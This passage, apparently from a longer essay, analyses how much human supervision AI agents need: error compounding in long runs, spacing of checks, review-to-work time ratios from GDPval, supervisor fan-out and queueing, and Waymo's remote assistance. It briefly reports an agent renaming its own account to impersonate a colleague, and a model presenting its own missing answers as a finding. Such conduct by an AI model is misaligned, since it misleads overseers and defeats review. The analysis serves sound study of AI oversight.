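*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) models a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q, while a contaminated run recovers with probability r or fails irreversibly with probability b. With q = 3%, b = 5% and no recovery, a run has about a 10% chance of getting through 100 steps without failing irreversibly. With r = 25%, the chance is about 60%, even though a clean run is still just as likely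 to become contaminated at each step.

A contaminated run recovers before it fails with probability r / (r + b), which is 5/6 here. Only one error in six is therefore fatal, and the long-run risk of failure is about 0.5% per step instead of 3%. The numbers are illustrative, but the model shows that long tasks can be made feasible either by reducing errors or by improving the chance of catching them in time. A supervisor who checks the work halfway through raises r, as does a program that tests the work or has several copies vote on each step.

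Wang and colleagues also examined how teams of agents handled errors in 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it. The paper also describes an agent that was supposed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

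The sample excludes runs in which the agents repaired their error and succeeded, so these findings describe failures but can't be used to estimate how often agents recover. An AI model also did the annotation, and people did not systematically check it. Still, the results suggest that noticing an error and correcting its cause are separate skills.

Errors may also make further errors more likely. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models on artificial tasks with a controlled number of steps. The compounding law fit most of the results better than a steady decline or a sudden drop. But accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and the models rarely recovered after a first error. On a task that required following a hidden chain from one point to the next, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time at eight steps. The compounding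 law would then predict 76% at sixteen steps, but the actual rate was 13%.

That is a much faster decline than METR's data suggest, and we can probably infer little from it about current models. Mittal tested old or small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Part of the decline may also come from counting the same error repeatedly. If a copy gets one account balance wrong, every later balance that depends on it will be wrong too, even if the copy does the rest of the arithmetic perfectly. Wang and colleagues cite better evidence that earlier errors cause new ones. Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into a model's record of its earlier work, and the model's later accuracy dropped.

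### How far apart to place the checks

If errors accumulate, a supervisor can cut a long task into segments and review each before the next begins. If a segment fails, only that segment has to be redone. Shorter segments require more reviews, though, so there should be a best segment length.

Take a copy with a constant hazard and a half-life of 12 hours. Suppose that reviews catch every error, that the copy can redo a failed segment for free, and that each attempt has the same chance of success. A segment of L hours passes with probability e^(−λL), so the supervisor reviews it e^(λL) times on average before accepting it. If each review takes c hours however long the segment is, the review time per accepted hour of work is

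c · e^(λL) / L

Review time per hour of accepted work is lowest when segments have length L = 1/λ, or 12 / ln 2, which is about 17 hours. Only 37% of these segments pass, but each one that passes yields 17 hours of work for a single review. Doubling the time per review, c, doubles the supervision needed for each hour of accepted work but does not change the best segment length.

The result changes if a longer segment takes longer to read. If review takes five minutes for every hour of work, the cost per accepted hour is 5 · e^(λL) minutes, which always increases with L. The supervisor should then check as often as possible, since waiting saves no reading and risks losing more work. Many real reviews probably require both a fixed time to recall the task and additional time for each page. The table gives the minutes of review per accepted hour in each case.

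| Length of segment | Chance of passing | 15 minutes per review | 5 minutes per hour of work | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 15.9 | 5.3 | 21.2 |
| 4 hours | 79% | 4.7 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| 6 hours | 71% | 3.5 | 7.1 | 10.6 |
| 12 hours | 50% | 2.5 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| 17 hours | 37% | 2.4 | 13.6 | 15.9 |
| 24 hours | 25% | 2.5 | 20.0 | 22.5 |

When review time has both a fixed part and a part that grows with segment length, the best length is about six hours. Even when review time is fixed, a firm might prefer segments shorter than 17 hours. Its copies do 2.7 hours of work for every hour accepted at that length, but only two at 12 hours, where review takes only slightly longer per accepted hour. Segments of 17 hours make sense only if computing is very cheap compared with the supervisor's time.

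The assumption about retries is the most doubtful. If the segments in the earlier mix of easy and hard tasks are eight hours long, an easy one needs 1.1 attempts on average and a hard one 256. The overall average is therefore about 129 attempts, not the 2.2 suggested by the average success rate of 46%. After two or three failures, the supervisor should conclude that the segment is hard and do it differently. Similarly, in 56 of the 95 failed runs in Wang and colleagues' study, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so restarting from an earlier point would have repeated it.

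Some tasks, including those METR chooses, also do not split easily into independent pieces. One example is debugging a complex system where each fix reveals new problems. Halfway through such a task, a supervisor may have nothing to meaningfully accept or reject.

### Firms that chain AI steps together

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) build the same trade-off into an economic model of the firm. Production is a sequence of steps, and a worker can do a step by hand or have AI do it and check the output. The firm can also join neighbouring steps into a chain, in which the AI passes each result to the next step and the worker checks only the final result.

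If the AI completes step i with probability q_i, and one attempt at the chain costs the worker t minutes for giving instructions and checking the output, the expected human time is

t / (q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n)

Suppose a task has three steps, the AI gets each right 90% of the time, and a check takes ten minutes whether it covers one step or all three. Failed work is redone and checked again. Checking every step then takes 33 minutes on average, while checking only at the end takes 14. At 50% reliability, checking every step takes 60 minutes and checking only at the end takes 80, because the full chain fails so often. More reliable AI therefore makes it worthwhile to run longer chains of steps between checks.

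As a result, firms may give AI a step that people do better. Suppose a worker could do the middle step by hand in five minutes, while using AI for that step alone would take 11 minutes of the worker's time. Doing it by hand would still break the chain in two and add a check, raising the total from 14 minutes to 27. Slightly better models may also change nothing until they make a longer chain worthwhile, and then the firm reorganises several steps at once. On this account, the number of checks per unit of output could fall suddenly, even if each check took as long as before.

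Demirer and colleagues find some support for this in data on occupations. The steps that people give to AI tend to be next to each other in the workflow. People use AI for fewer of the steps it suits when those steps are scattered through a job, and they are more likely to give it similar steps in occupations where they also give it the neighbouring ones. However, a GPT model supplied the order of the steps in each occupation. The data also do not include checking time, so they fit the idea that chains save human attention but do not show how much.

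The saving depends on the last step taking no longer to check when the AI has also done the earlier ones. In the paper's example, a data scientist verifies a report with the same effort whether or not the AI also collected the data. That would be true if a bad dataset made the report look obviously wrong. But in most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the error occurred in the first fifth of the run and became visible much later. A quick look at the report would not reveal that a plausible chart was built on the wrong data. To catch the error, the data scientist would have to go back through the earlier steps, which the chain was supposed to save them from checking.

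## What it costs a person to check AI work

The third premise is that checking the copies' work takes a lot of human time. How much depends on how far back the reviewer has to trace the work. A data scientist who can judge a report by reading it needs a few minutes, while one who has to trace every chart back to the raw data may need most of a day.

### Review cost and the review ratio

The review cost of a task is the time a person spends checking the output, or the wages for that time. Minutes alone do not show whether review is expensive. An hour of checking is cheap if the task would take a month by hand, and wasted if it would take forty minutes. The review ratio therefore compares the review time R with the time H that the person would need to do the task without AI:

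review ratio = R / H

Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to draft a contract and two hours to check a draft written by an AI copy. The review ratio, which is checking time divided by drafting time, is 0.2. Even if copies wrote perfect drafts instantly, a lawyer who checked every draft could handle only five times as many contracts as before. The limit is one divided by the review ratio, which is Amdahl's law with review as the part that AI does not speed up. At a ratio of 1, checking a draft takes as long as writing the contract, so the lawyer saves no time by using AI.

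*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes a different measure for software, the "verification tax", which is the cost of testing, review, security checks and rework divided by the cost of generating the code. The tax rises when generation gets cheaper, even if the cost of checking stays the same. If an AI worker writes a change for $1 and an engineer reviews it for $20, the tax is 20. If the price of computing halves, the tax rises to 40, although the firm is better off. The review ratio is more useful for the supervision claim because it compares human time with human time.

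Review can also impose a burden beyond the reviewer's wage because, as *Queue & AI* (2026) points out, every minute spent on one output delays the tasks waiting behind it.

### Checking an answer and taking responsibility for it

An engineer approving a calculation for a steel beam can spend five minutes running the numbers through a second program, and if the results agree, the arithmetic is probably right. But before she signs the drawing, she also needs to know which loads the calculation includes and omits, and whether the beam would still hold if the client added a floor. Working that out from somebody else's calculation can take nearly as long as doing her own.

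Review time depends on whether the reviewer only wants to know if the output is right or is also accountable for it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) makes a similar point about research papers. Readers can check some parts by skimming, but to check others they have to follow the argument's internal logic. An author can lay out the argument clearly once so that each reader doesn't have to reconstruct it. By the same reasoning, a copy that lists its sources and assumptions may save more human time than one that makes slightly fewer errors.

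A second AI model can help with the first kind of checking but is less help with the second. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which deals with fields where errors have very serious consequences, argues that when a person is accountable, someone must also check the AI's verification. If the person who used the AI skips the checking, the next reader has to do it. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) describes this problem in peer review, where reviewers cannot realistically reconstruct every AI-assisted analysis or find every assumption behind a conclusion.

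### GDPval's calculation

In 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the effect of review on 220 of GDPval's professional tasks. A professional needed 404 minutes on average to do one of these tasks, which cost $361 at median wages. The experts who graded the AI's work took 109 minutes, or $86. The review ratio was therefore 0.27 in time and 0.24 in money. The time ratio is equivalent to 16 minutes of review per hour of work, about three times the five minutes per hour that the supervisor spent reading in the earlier example.

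GPT-5 finished a task about 90 times faster than the professional, in roughly four and a half minutes, and at 1/474 of the cost. These figures leave out checking. To include it, Patwardhan and colleagues imagine a professional who tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result is not good enough. If M is the model's time and w the share of its outputs that pass, the expected time is

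T₁ = M + R + (1 − w) H

For GPT-5, w was 39%, so the task takes 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes. That is only 1.12 times faster than working without AI.

The professional could also try up to n times before giving up. Each attempt costs M + R, and a further attempt is necessary only if all the earlier ones failed, so

Tₙ = (M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ) / w + (1 − w)ⁿ H

If the professional never gives up, the last term is zero and the time becomes (M + R) / w, or 291 minutes for GPT-5, which is 1.39 times faster than working by hand.

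| Model | Share of outputs that pass | Speedup without review | Speedup, one try | Speedup, unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o was the fastest of the four models and the only one that made the professional slower. An attempt costs M + R minutes and saves the professional wH minutes on average, so it is worthwhile only if

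w > (M + R) / H

The model's own time is small here, so using it saves time only if its pass rate exceeds the ratio of review time to the time the task takes without the model. GPT-4o passed 12.5% of the time and needed about 27% to break even. Each attempt lost time on average, and a professional who kept trying until an output passed would have taken more than twice as long as one who never used the model. o4-mini was just above the threshold and saved almost no time.

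### The same calculation with a newer model

Models have improved a great deal since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (April 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons with professionals. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (July 2026) gives only Elo ratings for a later version of the test, which rank models against one another.

GPT-5's 39% probably includes ties, as GPT-5.2's 70.9% does, so the two figures are comparable. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* compares the 70.9% with a figure for GPT-5 of 38.8%, nearly identical to the 39%. However, Patwardhan and colleagues define w as the share of outputs that experts rated better than the professional's, which would exclude ties, and Epoch AI notes that GDPval's leaderboard reports wins separately from wins plus ties.

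The formulas also depend on the model's working time, which may have increased. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* describes that model as more than 11 times faster than professionals, which means up to 37 minutes per task, compared with four and a half minutes for GPT-5. If GPT-5.5's time is between those two and review still takes 109 minutes, the speedup is 2.0 to 2.3 with one try and 2.4 to 3.0 with unlimited tries.

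The professional can do something else while the model works, so only the minutes a person spends count against the supply of supervisors. With GPT-5, each task took 109 minutes of review and, on average, 246 minutes of redoing failed work. With GPT-5.5, the redoing falls to 61 minutes and the review stays at 109. In 2025, halving the failure rate would have saved 123 minutes per task, and halving the review time would have saved 55. Now halving the failure rate would save about 30 minutes and halving the review time would still save 55, so making the work easier to check would help more.

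This assumes that review takes as long as before. Review could be faster now because newer models produce fewer broken files and leave out fewer parts, but it could also be slower because the remaining errors are harder to find.

### What a failed draft costs to fix

GDPval's formulas treat a failed draft as worthless. In practice, a report with one wrong total may need a minute's correction, while a report built on the wrong data may have to go in the bin. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that nobody measured this cost and replaces the single estimate with a range. If every failed draft needs a complete redo, GPT-5's one-try speedup is 1.12, as before. If corrections take no time at all, it is

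404 / (4.5 + 109) = 3.56

The upper figure doesn't depend on the quality of the model, because even a perfect model's work would go through review. If the model also produced its work instantly, the speedup would be 404 / 109, or about 3.7. Lijo shows that the speedup for a professional who reviews everything is below four unless review itself gets faster. When OpenAI announced GDPval, it said that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. With GPT-5.5, the same method gives a speedup of roughly 2.0 to 3.6.

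Where a firm falls within the range also depends on its standards. Experts who rated the severity of GPT-5's GDPval failures called about 29% of them bad or catastrophic and judged 23% to be better than the professional's work after all. Most of the rest were acceptable but weaker. By those ratings, about 18% of all GPT-5's outputs were unfit for use. A customer willing to accept usable work that was weaker than a professional's would have had a one-try speedup of about 2.2 instead of 1.12.

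Lijo is an independent researcher who collected no new data on people, and the range is only as accurate as GDPval's averages. The true speedup for GPT-5 could also be below 1.12, the low end of the range, because the calculation multiplies the average failure rate by the average length of a task. Models won most often on tasks of under two hours, so the tasks that professionals had to redo would be longer than average. Lijo's paper also models how long a reviewer should keep looking for errors. That model makes stronger assumptions, such as at most one serious error per draft, but the range does not depend on it.

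### Grading time and review time

The most important number in these calculations, 109 minutes, measures grading rather than review. The graders compared two or more unlabelled pieces of work and wrote detailed reasons for their ranking, so they read more than a reviewer of a single draft would. The figure also covers only the first time each expert graded a task, when they still had to learn what it was about, which a manager who set the task would already know. Patwardhan and colleagues expect review to get faster as a professional gains experience with a task.

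But a grader only had to decide which piece of work was better. A reviewer who will sign a financial report or send a legal opinion to a client has to look for every serious error, including those that would not change the ranking. The 109-minute figure could therefore be too high for routine work and too low for work that carries personal liability.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers never approve a bad draft. Suppose they approved one in five of the GPT-5 drafts that should have failed. About 12 of every 100 drafts would then be used despite falling short. The professional would redo fewer tasks, so the measured speedup would rise from 1.12 to 1.30, but it wouldn't account for the consequences of the missed errors. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their figures leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

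### Review ratios in other fields

Few experiments time the checking separately from the rest of the work. The main published results that Lijo collects give the total time people took with and without AI. These totals still set an upper limit on the review ratio, because checking cannot take longer than the whole task. If a writer using AI needs 60% of the usual time, including giving instructions and making corrections, then checking takes at most 60% of the usual time.

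| Work | Time with AI as a share of time without it | Review ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval tasks in 44 occupations | not measured | 0.27, from grading time |
| A short programming task | 0.44 | at most 0.44 |
| Professional writing | 0.60 | at most 0.60 |
| Consulting tasks that suited the model | 0.75 | at most 0.75 |
| A consulting task that did not suit the model | 0.69 to 0.82 | at most 0.82 |
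| Experienced developers' work on their own projects | 1.19 | no useful limit |
| Physicians' decisions about patient care | above 1 | no useful limit |

The limits are loose, and they describe how much people checked rather than how much they should have. Consultants using AI on the task that did not suit the model finished sooner than colleagues without AI, but only 60% to 71% of them were correct, compared with 84.5% of those colleagues. They probably saved some of that time by skipping checks they should have done. The physicians took about two minutes longer per case with GPT-4 and made better decisions.

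One field can also have several ratios. If a copy marks a suspicious spot on a medical scan, a radiologist can check that spot. If the copy reports that the scan is clear, she has to search the whole image again, which is the job she would have done without AI. Similarly, an accountant can quickly compare an expense in the books with its receipt, but has to go through everything to find an expense that is missing. Someone who measures only the errors in what a copy writes may therefore find a low ratio and miss that the ratio is near 1 for what it leaves out.

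A tool's design also affects how much of its output people must review. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which examines AI tools for regulated firms, found that reviewers had to check all of a plain tool's output because it gave them no basis for checking less. When the tool cited its sources and stated its confidence, they could skip about half, and errors stayed within the permitted limit in 17 of 20 configurations. If GDPval's professionals could safely skip half of their reviews in the same way, the average review time would fall from 109 minutes to about 53, and the highest possible speedup would roughly double. The paper also warns against estimating the burden with hindsight, because someone who already knows which answers are wrong can choose precisely what to check. Such estimates were too low by a factor of about 2.7.

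### Four examples

A Sudoku is the easiest case. A solved grid has nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, and each must contain the digits 1 to 9 once. A person can check these 27 groups in about two minutes, and should also compare the grid with the original clues in case the copy changed one. If the puzzle would take half an hour to solve, the review ratio is about 0.07. The reviewer doesn't need to know how the copy found the solution, because the check covers everything anyone could later ask about the grid.

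A list of legal citations seems similar, but it needs several kinds of check. Suppose a brief cites 30 cases that a lawyer would have needed 12 hours to research. Confirming that each case exists takes perhaps a minute per case, so the ratio of checking time to research time is about 0.04. Confirming that each case supports the point it is cited for requires reading part of the judgment. At 15 minutes per case, this adds seven and a half hours and brings the ratio to about 0.67. The lawyer would have to redo the research to find out whether the brief omits a case that defeats its argument.

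People may skip even the quickest of these checks. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) cites an examination of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. At least 50 contained fabricated citations, although three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. The reviewers could have looked up every reference, but peer review already took more than 100 million hours worldwide in 2020, and at that volume even relatively quick checks take a lot of time in total.

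A financial model is partly like the Sudoku, because a reviewer can recalculate the formulas and compare the inputs with a company's published accounts. In Lijo's invented example, an analyst who would need 90 minutes to prepare a page of figures by hand checks a copy's version and corrects two errors in 34 minutes, so the review ratio is at most 0.38. But a valuation also depends on judgement, such as how fast earnings will grow. If a company earns $10 million a year, the investor wants a return of 8%, and earnings grow by 3% a year forever, the company is worth 10 / (0.08 − 0.03) = $200 million. With growth of 4%, it is worth $250 million. Both spreadsheets can be free of mistakes, so the reviewer has to study the company's market to choose between them, and that may be most of the work of building the model.

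Finally, the review ratio depends on the reviewer as well as the task. Suppose a copy translates a contract into Japanese for a manager who reads only English. He cannot check it himself, however much time he has. A bilingual lawyer could compare the two versions clause by clause, perhaps in much less time than a new translation would take. The manager could ask a second model to translate the contract back into English. That would probably expose a missing clause, but not an error that both models share or a Japanese term with a different legal effect. A firm with many idle managers can therefore still be short of people who can check a particular kind of work.

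### Whether review is a new cost

One objection is that reviewing AI work adds nothing to a firm's costs, because managers already read what their employees write. GDPval's calculation is unfair to AI because it counts 109 minutes for reviewing the model's work and none for reviewing the professional's, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. It also assumes that the professional's work is always acceptable.

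If a manager spends 109 minutes reviewing every piece of work, whoever produced it, each task takes 404 + 109 = 513 human minutes without AI. With GPT-5, the manager spends 109 minutes reviewing the draft, and in 61% of cases it takes another 513 to redo the task and review it again, for an average of 422 minutes. Counting human minutes only, including the review of human work raises the speedup from 1.14 to 1.22 for GPT-5 and from 2.4 to 2.8 for GPT-5.5. The highest possible speedup rises from 3.7 to 4.7. Reviewing human work therefore makes a real difference to the comparison, particularly for good models.

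But almost all the savings are in the professionals' time. The manager spends 109 minutes per finished task without AI, about 125 with GPT-5.5 and 175 with GPT-5. The time rises with AI because the manager reviews the failed drafts as well as the professionals' replacements. If managers are already short of time, the firm would finish fewer tasks than before unless it moved some of its professionals into reviewing.

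A manager can also take responsibility for an employee's work more easily. Someone who has spent seven hours on a report knows why it omits the German sales figures and can quickly tell the manager. An AI copy can produce an explanation too, but the manager then has to check whether it is true. People's work still needs correction after review. Lijo calculates that the 16 experienced software developers in METR's experiment spent an average of 9.7 minutes per task fixing their code after review when they worked without AI and 14.9 minutes when they could use it. The difference is not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that AI-assisted work needs more fixing.

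The effort of producing work also used to limit how much of it reached reviewers. Until the end of January 2026, cURL, a widely used open-source program, paid outsiders who reported security flaws. AI-generated reports made up about 20% of submissions in 2025, according to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, and the valid share of all reports fell to roughly 5%, so the project's volunteers had to read about twenty reports to find one real flaw. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, cited the volume of poor AI-generated reports when he ended the payments. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes making senders bear some of the burden of review. An institution would estimate the review effort each submission requires, cap the total it accepts in each period, and charge senders who exceed their allowance.

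## How many AI workers one person can supervise

Someone who needs 109 minutes to review a task can check about four tasks in a working day, so the fourth premise is plainly true when a supervisor reviews every task. But a supervisor doesn't have to read everything. If AI workers can operate alone most of the time and ask for help when they need it, one person may be able to supervise dozens of them.

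### Fan-out

Engineers met this problem earlier with robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can operate at once. It depends on the neglect time NT, which is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops too far, and the interaction time IT, which is how long a person then has to spend on it. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives the formula as

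fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

A robot that works alone for 55 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention takes up a twelfth of a person's time, so one person could operate twelve of them.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested a version of this formula in experiments where users sent simulated robots to search an area. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that adding robots brought diminishing returns after about eight, a number Olsen and Wood expected to vary greatly with the task. *FleetScape* (2026) still used the formula to decide how many drones to give each pilot in a study. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Half of these interactions were take-offs that took five seconds, and the others took 38 or 51 seconds. These times imply a fan-out of 9 to 12 drones.

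The simple formula assumes that the operator is free whenever a machine needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that waiting has to be included, because a drone that waits too long may fail. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, list two kinds of delay besides the interaction itself. A drone may wait while the operator deals with other drones, and it may wait again while the operator works out what is happening. The corrected formula adds both delays to the interaction time:

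fan-out = NT / (IT + waiting time) + 1

If the robot in the example waits five minutes for its turn and three more while the operator works out what is happening, the fan-out falls from 12 to about 5. In Cummings and Mitchell's study, operators of a highly automated system had to handle only exceptions, but the time they took to understand each situation still reduced their capacity by 36%.

### Reviewing, watching and answering

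When a person reviews every output, the neglect time is the time a copy takes to finish a task. GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes for a GDPval task and the review took 109, so the fan-out was

(4.5 + 109) / 109 = 1.04

One reviewer could therefore keep only one copy busy. With a newer model that takes 37 minutes per task, fan-out would rise to 1.3, but only because the copy is slower. The reviewer would still get through about one task every two hours. Since an idle copy costs little, it makes more sense to measure this kind of work by how many tasks one person can handle in an hour than by fan-out. Fan-out is more useful for cars and drones because they can't finish a day's work in a few minutes.

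A person who watches an AI worker continuously has a fan-out of one, because the neglect time is zero. Ho supervised this way when he watched the agent's cursor hover over the publishing button. If one person runs six copies on six screens, each copy works unwatched most of the time.

One person can supervise many more copies of an AI if they only answer escalations, which are cases a copy hands to a person because a rule requires it or because the copy is unsure. The supervisor never sees the rest of the work, so how many copies one person can supervise depends on how often the copies escalate and how long each answer takes.

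*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates the operator's workload for robots that learn to handle small objects. Each robot needed 21 to 45 seconds of human help during a run of 17 to 41 minutes. One operator with ten such robots would be busy between 8.5% and 31% of the time, depending on the task. According to the paper, these averages put no limit on how many robots call for help at the same moment or how long they wait. The averages alone therefore don't show that the operator could take on thirty robots, or even a hundred.

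### Why a busy supervisor becomes slow

Suppose a supervisor takes 15 minutes per case on average and can therefore handle μ = 4 cases an hour. If λ cases arrive per hour, the average time from a case's arrival to its answer, in hours, is

1 / (μ − λ)

At 3.2 cases an hour, the supervisor is busy 80% of the time and each copy waits an hour and a quarter, including the 15 minutes of work on its own case. Increasing the rate by 19%, to 3.8 cases an hour, quadruples the wait to five hours, even though the supervisor still has an average of three free minutes an hour.

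A supervisor can't save up idle time for busier periods. If a supervisor can handle four cases an hour, and none arrive between nine and ten but six arrive between ten and eleven, two are still waiting at eleven. A supervisor with plenty of spare time soon catches up, while one who is busy 95% of the time may take days.

The formula assumes that cases arrive randomly and independently, that they wait in one queue for one supervisor, and that some take much longer than others. If every case took exactly 15 minutes, the waits would be 45 minutes and a little over two and a half hours. The formula also assumes that cases keep arriving at the same rate however many are already waiting. At 3.8 cases an hour, it predicts an average of 19 unfinished cases, but ten copies can have at most ten if each one stops until it gets its answer, so the waits for a small team are shorter than the formula predicts.

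Sharing a queue makes a bigger difference. The table compares one supervisor with a team of ten who share a queue, with the same number of cases per person.

| Cases per supervisor per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait, one supervisor | Average wait, ten with a shared queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 50% | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 3.2 | 80% | 75 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 3.6 | 90% | 150 minutes | 25 minutes |
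| 3.8 | 95% | 300 minutes | 40 minutes |

If a firm needs answers within half an hour on average, a lone supervisor has to be idle half the time, but supervisors on a large team can be busy more than 90% of the time. A large firm can therefore run nearly twice as many AI copies per supervisor as a firm with only one supervisor. This works only if everyone on the team can handle every case. If a firm has nine managers and one lawyer who reads Japanese, its Japanese contracts all have to wait for the lawyer, as if the firm had only one supervisor.

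### Waymo's remote assistance agents

The best-documented case of supervision by escalation is probably Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. When a car's software meets an ambiguous situation, it can send a question to a human remote assistance agent. The agent might suggest a path around an obstacle, and the software then decides whether to follow the advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove over four million miles a week.

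That makes about 43 cars per agent. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so the cars drove about 340 miles for each agent-hour. The mileage is more informative because the 3,000 cars include parked and charging ones. If a moving car averages 15 to 20 miles an hour, each agent covered 17 to 23 moving cars.

Waymo keeps confidential how often its cars request help. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who questioned seven companies about remote assistance in February 2026, Waymo said that requests are answered within seconds on average, and that the software resolves the vast majority of them before an agent replies. If each answer takes an agent 30 seconds, the published figures are consistent with anything from one answer every three miles, with agents constantly busy, to one every 280 miles, with agents idle 99% of the time. If agents are idle that much, Waymo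 could run many more cars with the same number of agents, at least on a normal day.

The 70 agents include a team that deals with collisions and the police, but not the mechanics, cleaners and depot workers. Waymo says in its letter that the agents are a relatively small portion of the staff who support the fleet, so a ratio of 43 cars per agent means far fewer cars per employee.

The number of vehicles per agent may have risen since. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) puts the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October. With 70 agents, that would be 57 to 64 vehicles each, but Waymo may well have hired more. In its letter, Waymo says it expects staffing to change as the software improves, and that requests per mile have already fallen materially.

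Other operators have disclosed less. None of the seven companies gave a ratio in its letter, and all of them refused to reveal how often their staff intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Motional's letter reports that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were about unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now, because its cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding things. These percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

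Zoox's letter contains the clearest evidence that a shortage of supervisors can limit how many machines a company uses. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are, and if necessary it will call in more of them, move work to another centre or reduce the number of available taxis. If it has to reduce the number of taxis, it has too few staff for the cars and computers it already has.

### When every car asks at once

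On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a human agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the answer. According to Waymo's filing to California's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026), the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above its usual level, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m.

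Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But the waiting had serious effects. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times and that one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. At a March 2026 hearing about the blackout, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars, although anyone could have estimated it from the company's February figures.

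Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the incident an "operational management failure". In terms of the queueing model, cases were no longer arriving independently, because one event led many cars to request help at about the same time. The delays then caused further delays. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so they may have had to be freed in a particular order.

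Copies of an AI model in an office could cause the same kind of surge. If a tax authority changes a form overnight, every copy that processes the form may stop over the same question the next morning. Because the copies share their weights, they are more likely to get stuck at the same time than a group of clerks, some of whom would have read about the change. A firm with only enough supervisors for an average day would then have most of its copies waiting for help.

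Identical questions also have an advantage, because one answer can settle them all. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* points out that an operator who sends one command to many robots spends much less time on each. Waymo has since built a way to mark a whole region as having a blackout, which gives the cars the missing context and reduces their requests. On such a day, a firm needs a supervisor who notices that 500 cases raise the same question, and a tool for answering them together.

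### Which office tasks could work the same way

Waymo's ratio is possible because its cars can usually detect when they need help and wait for it safely. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes the same design for driverless trucks. If nobody answers a truck's request for help, it pulls off the freeway or makes another safe manoeuvre. The vehicles' questions also tend to be short, and the person answering can see most of what matters through the cameras.

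Some office work is similar. A copy that pays invoices can hold any invoice whose bank details have changed since the last payment. The invoice can wait until the afternoon without harm, and a clerk can check the new details with one phone call. Refunds above a fixed limit and insurance claims with a missing document can be handled the same way. In each case a simple rule triggers the escalation, so the firm doesn't have to rely on the copy's judgement.

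Waiting for workers to ask questions does not suit a legal brief that may omit the decisive case, because nothing in the brief would reveal the gap. It also would have failed in the pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra presented its own missing answers as a finding. The copy had no doubt to escalate, so the supervisor would have heard nothing. Work on a live database is unsuitable for a different reason, since the damage may come before anyone has time to answer.

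Where no rule is available, the value of escalation depends on how well a copy's confidence separates its failures from its successes. Suppose copies process 1,000 claims and get 100 wrong. They escalate the 150 claims they are least sure about, which include 80 of the wrong ones. The clerk reads 150 claims instead of 1,000 and can therefore supervise almost seven times as many copies, but never sees the other 20 errors. If the copies had chosen 150 claims at random, the clerk would have missed about 85 errors.

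### Whether supervisors still catch the errors

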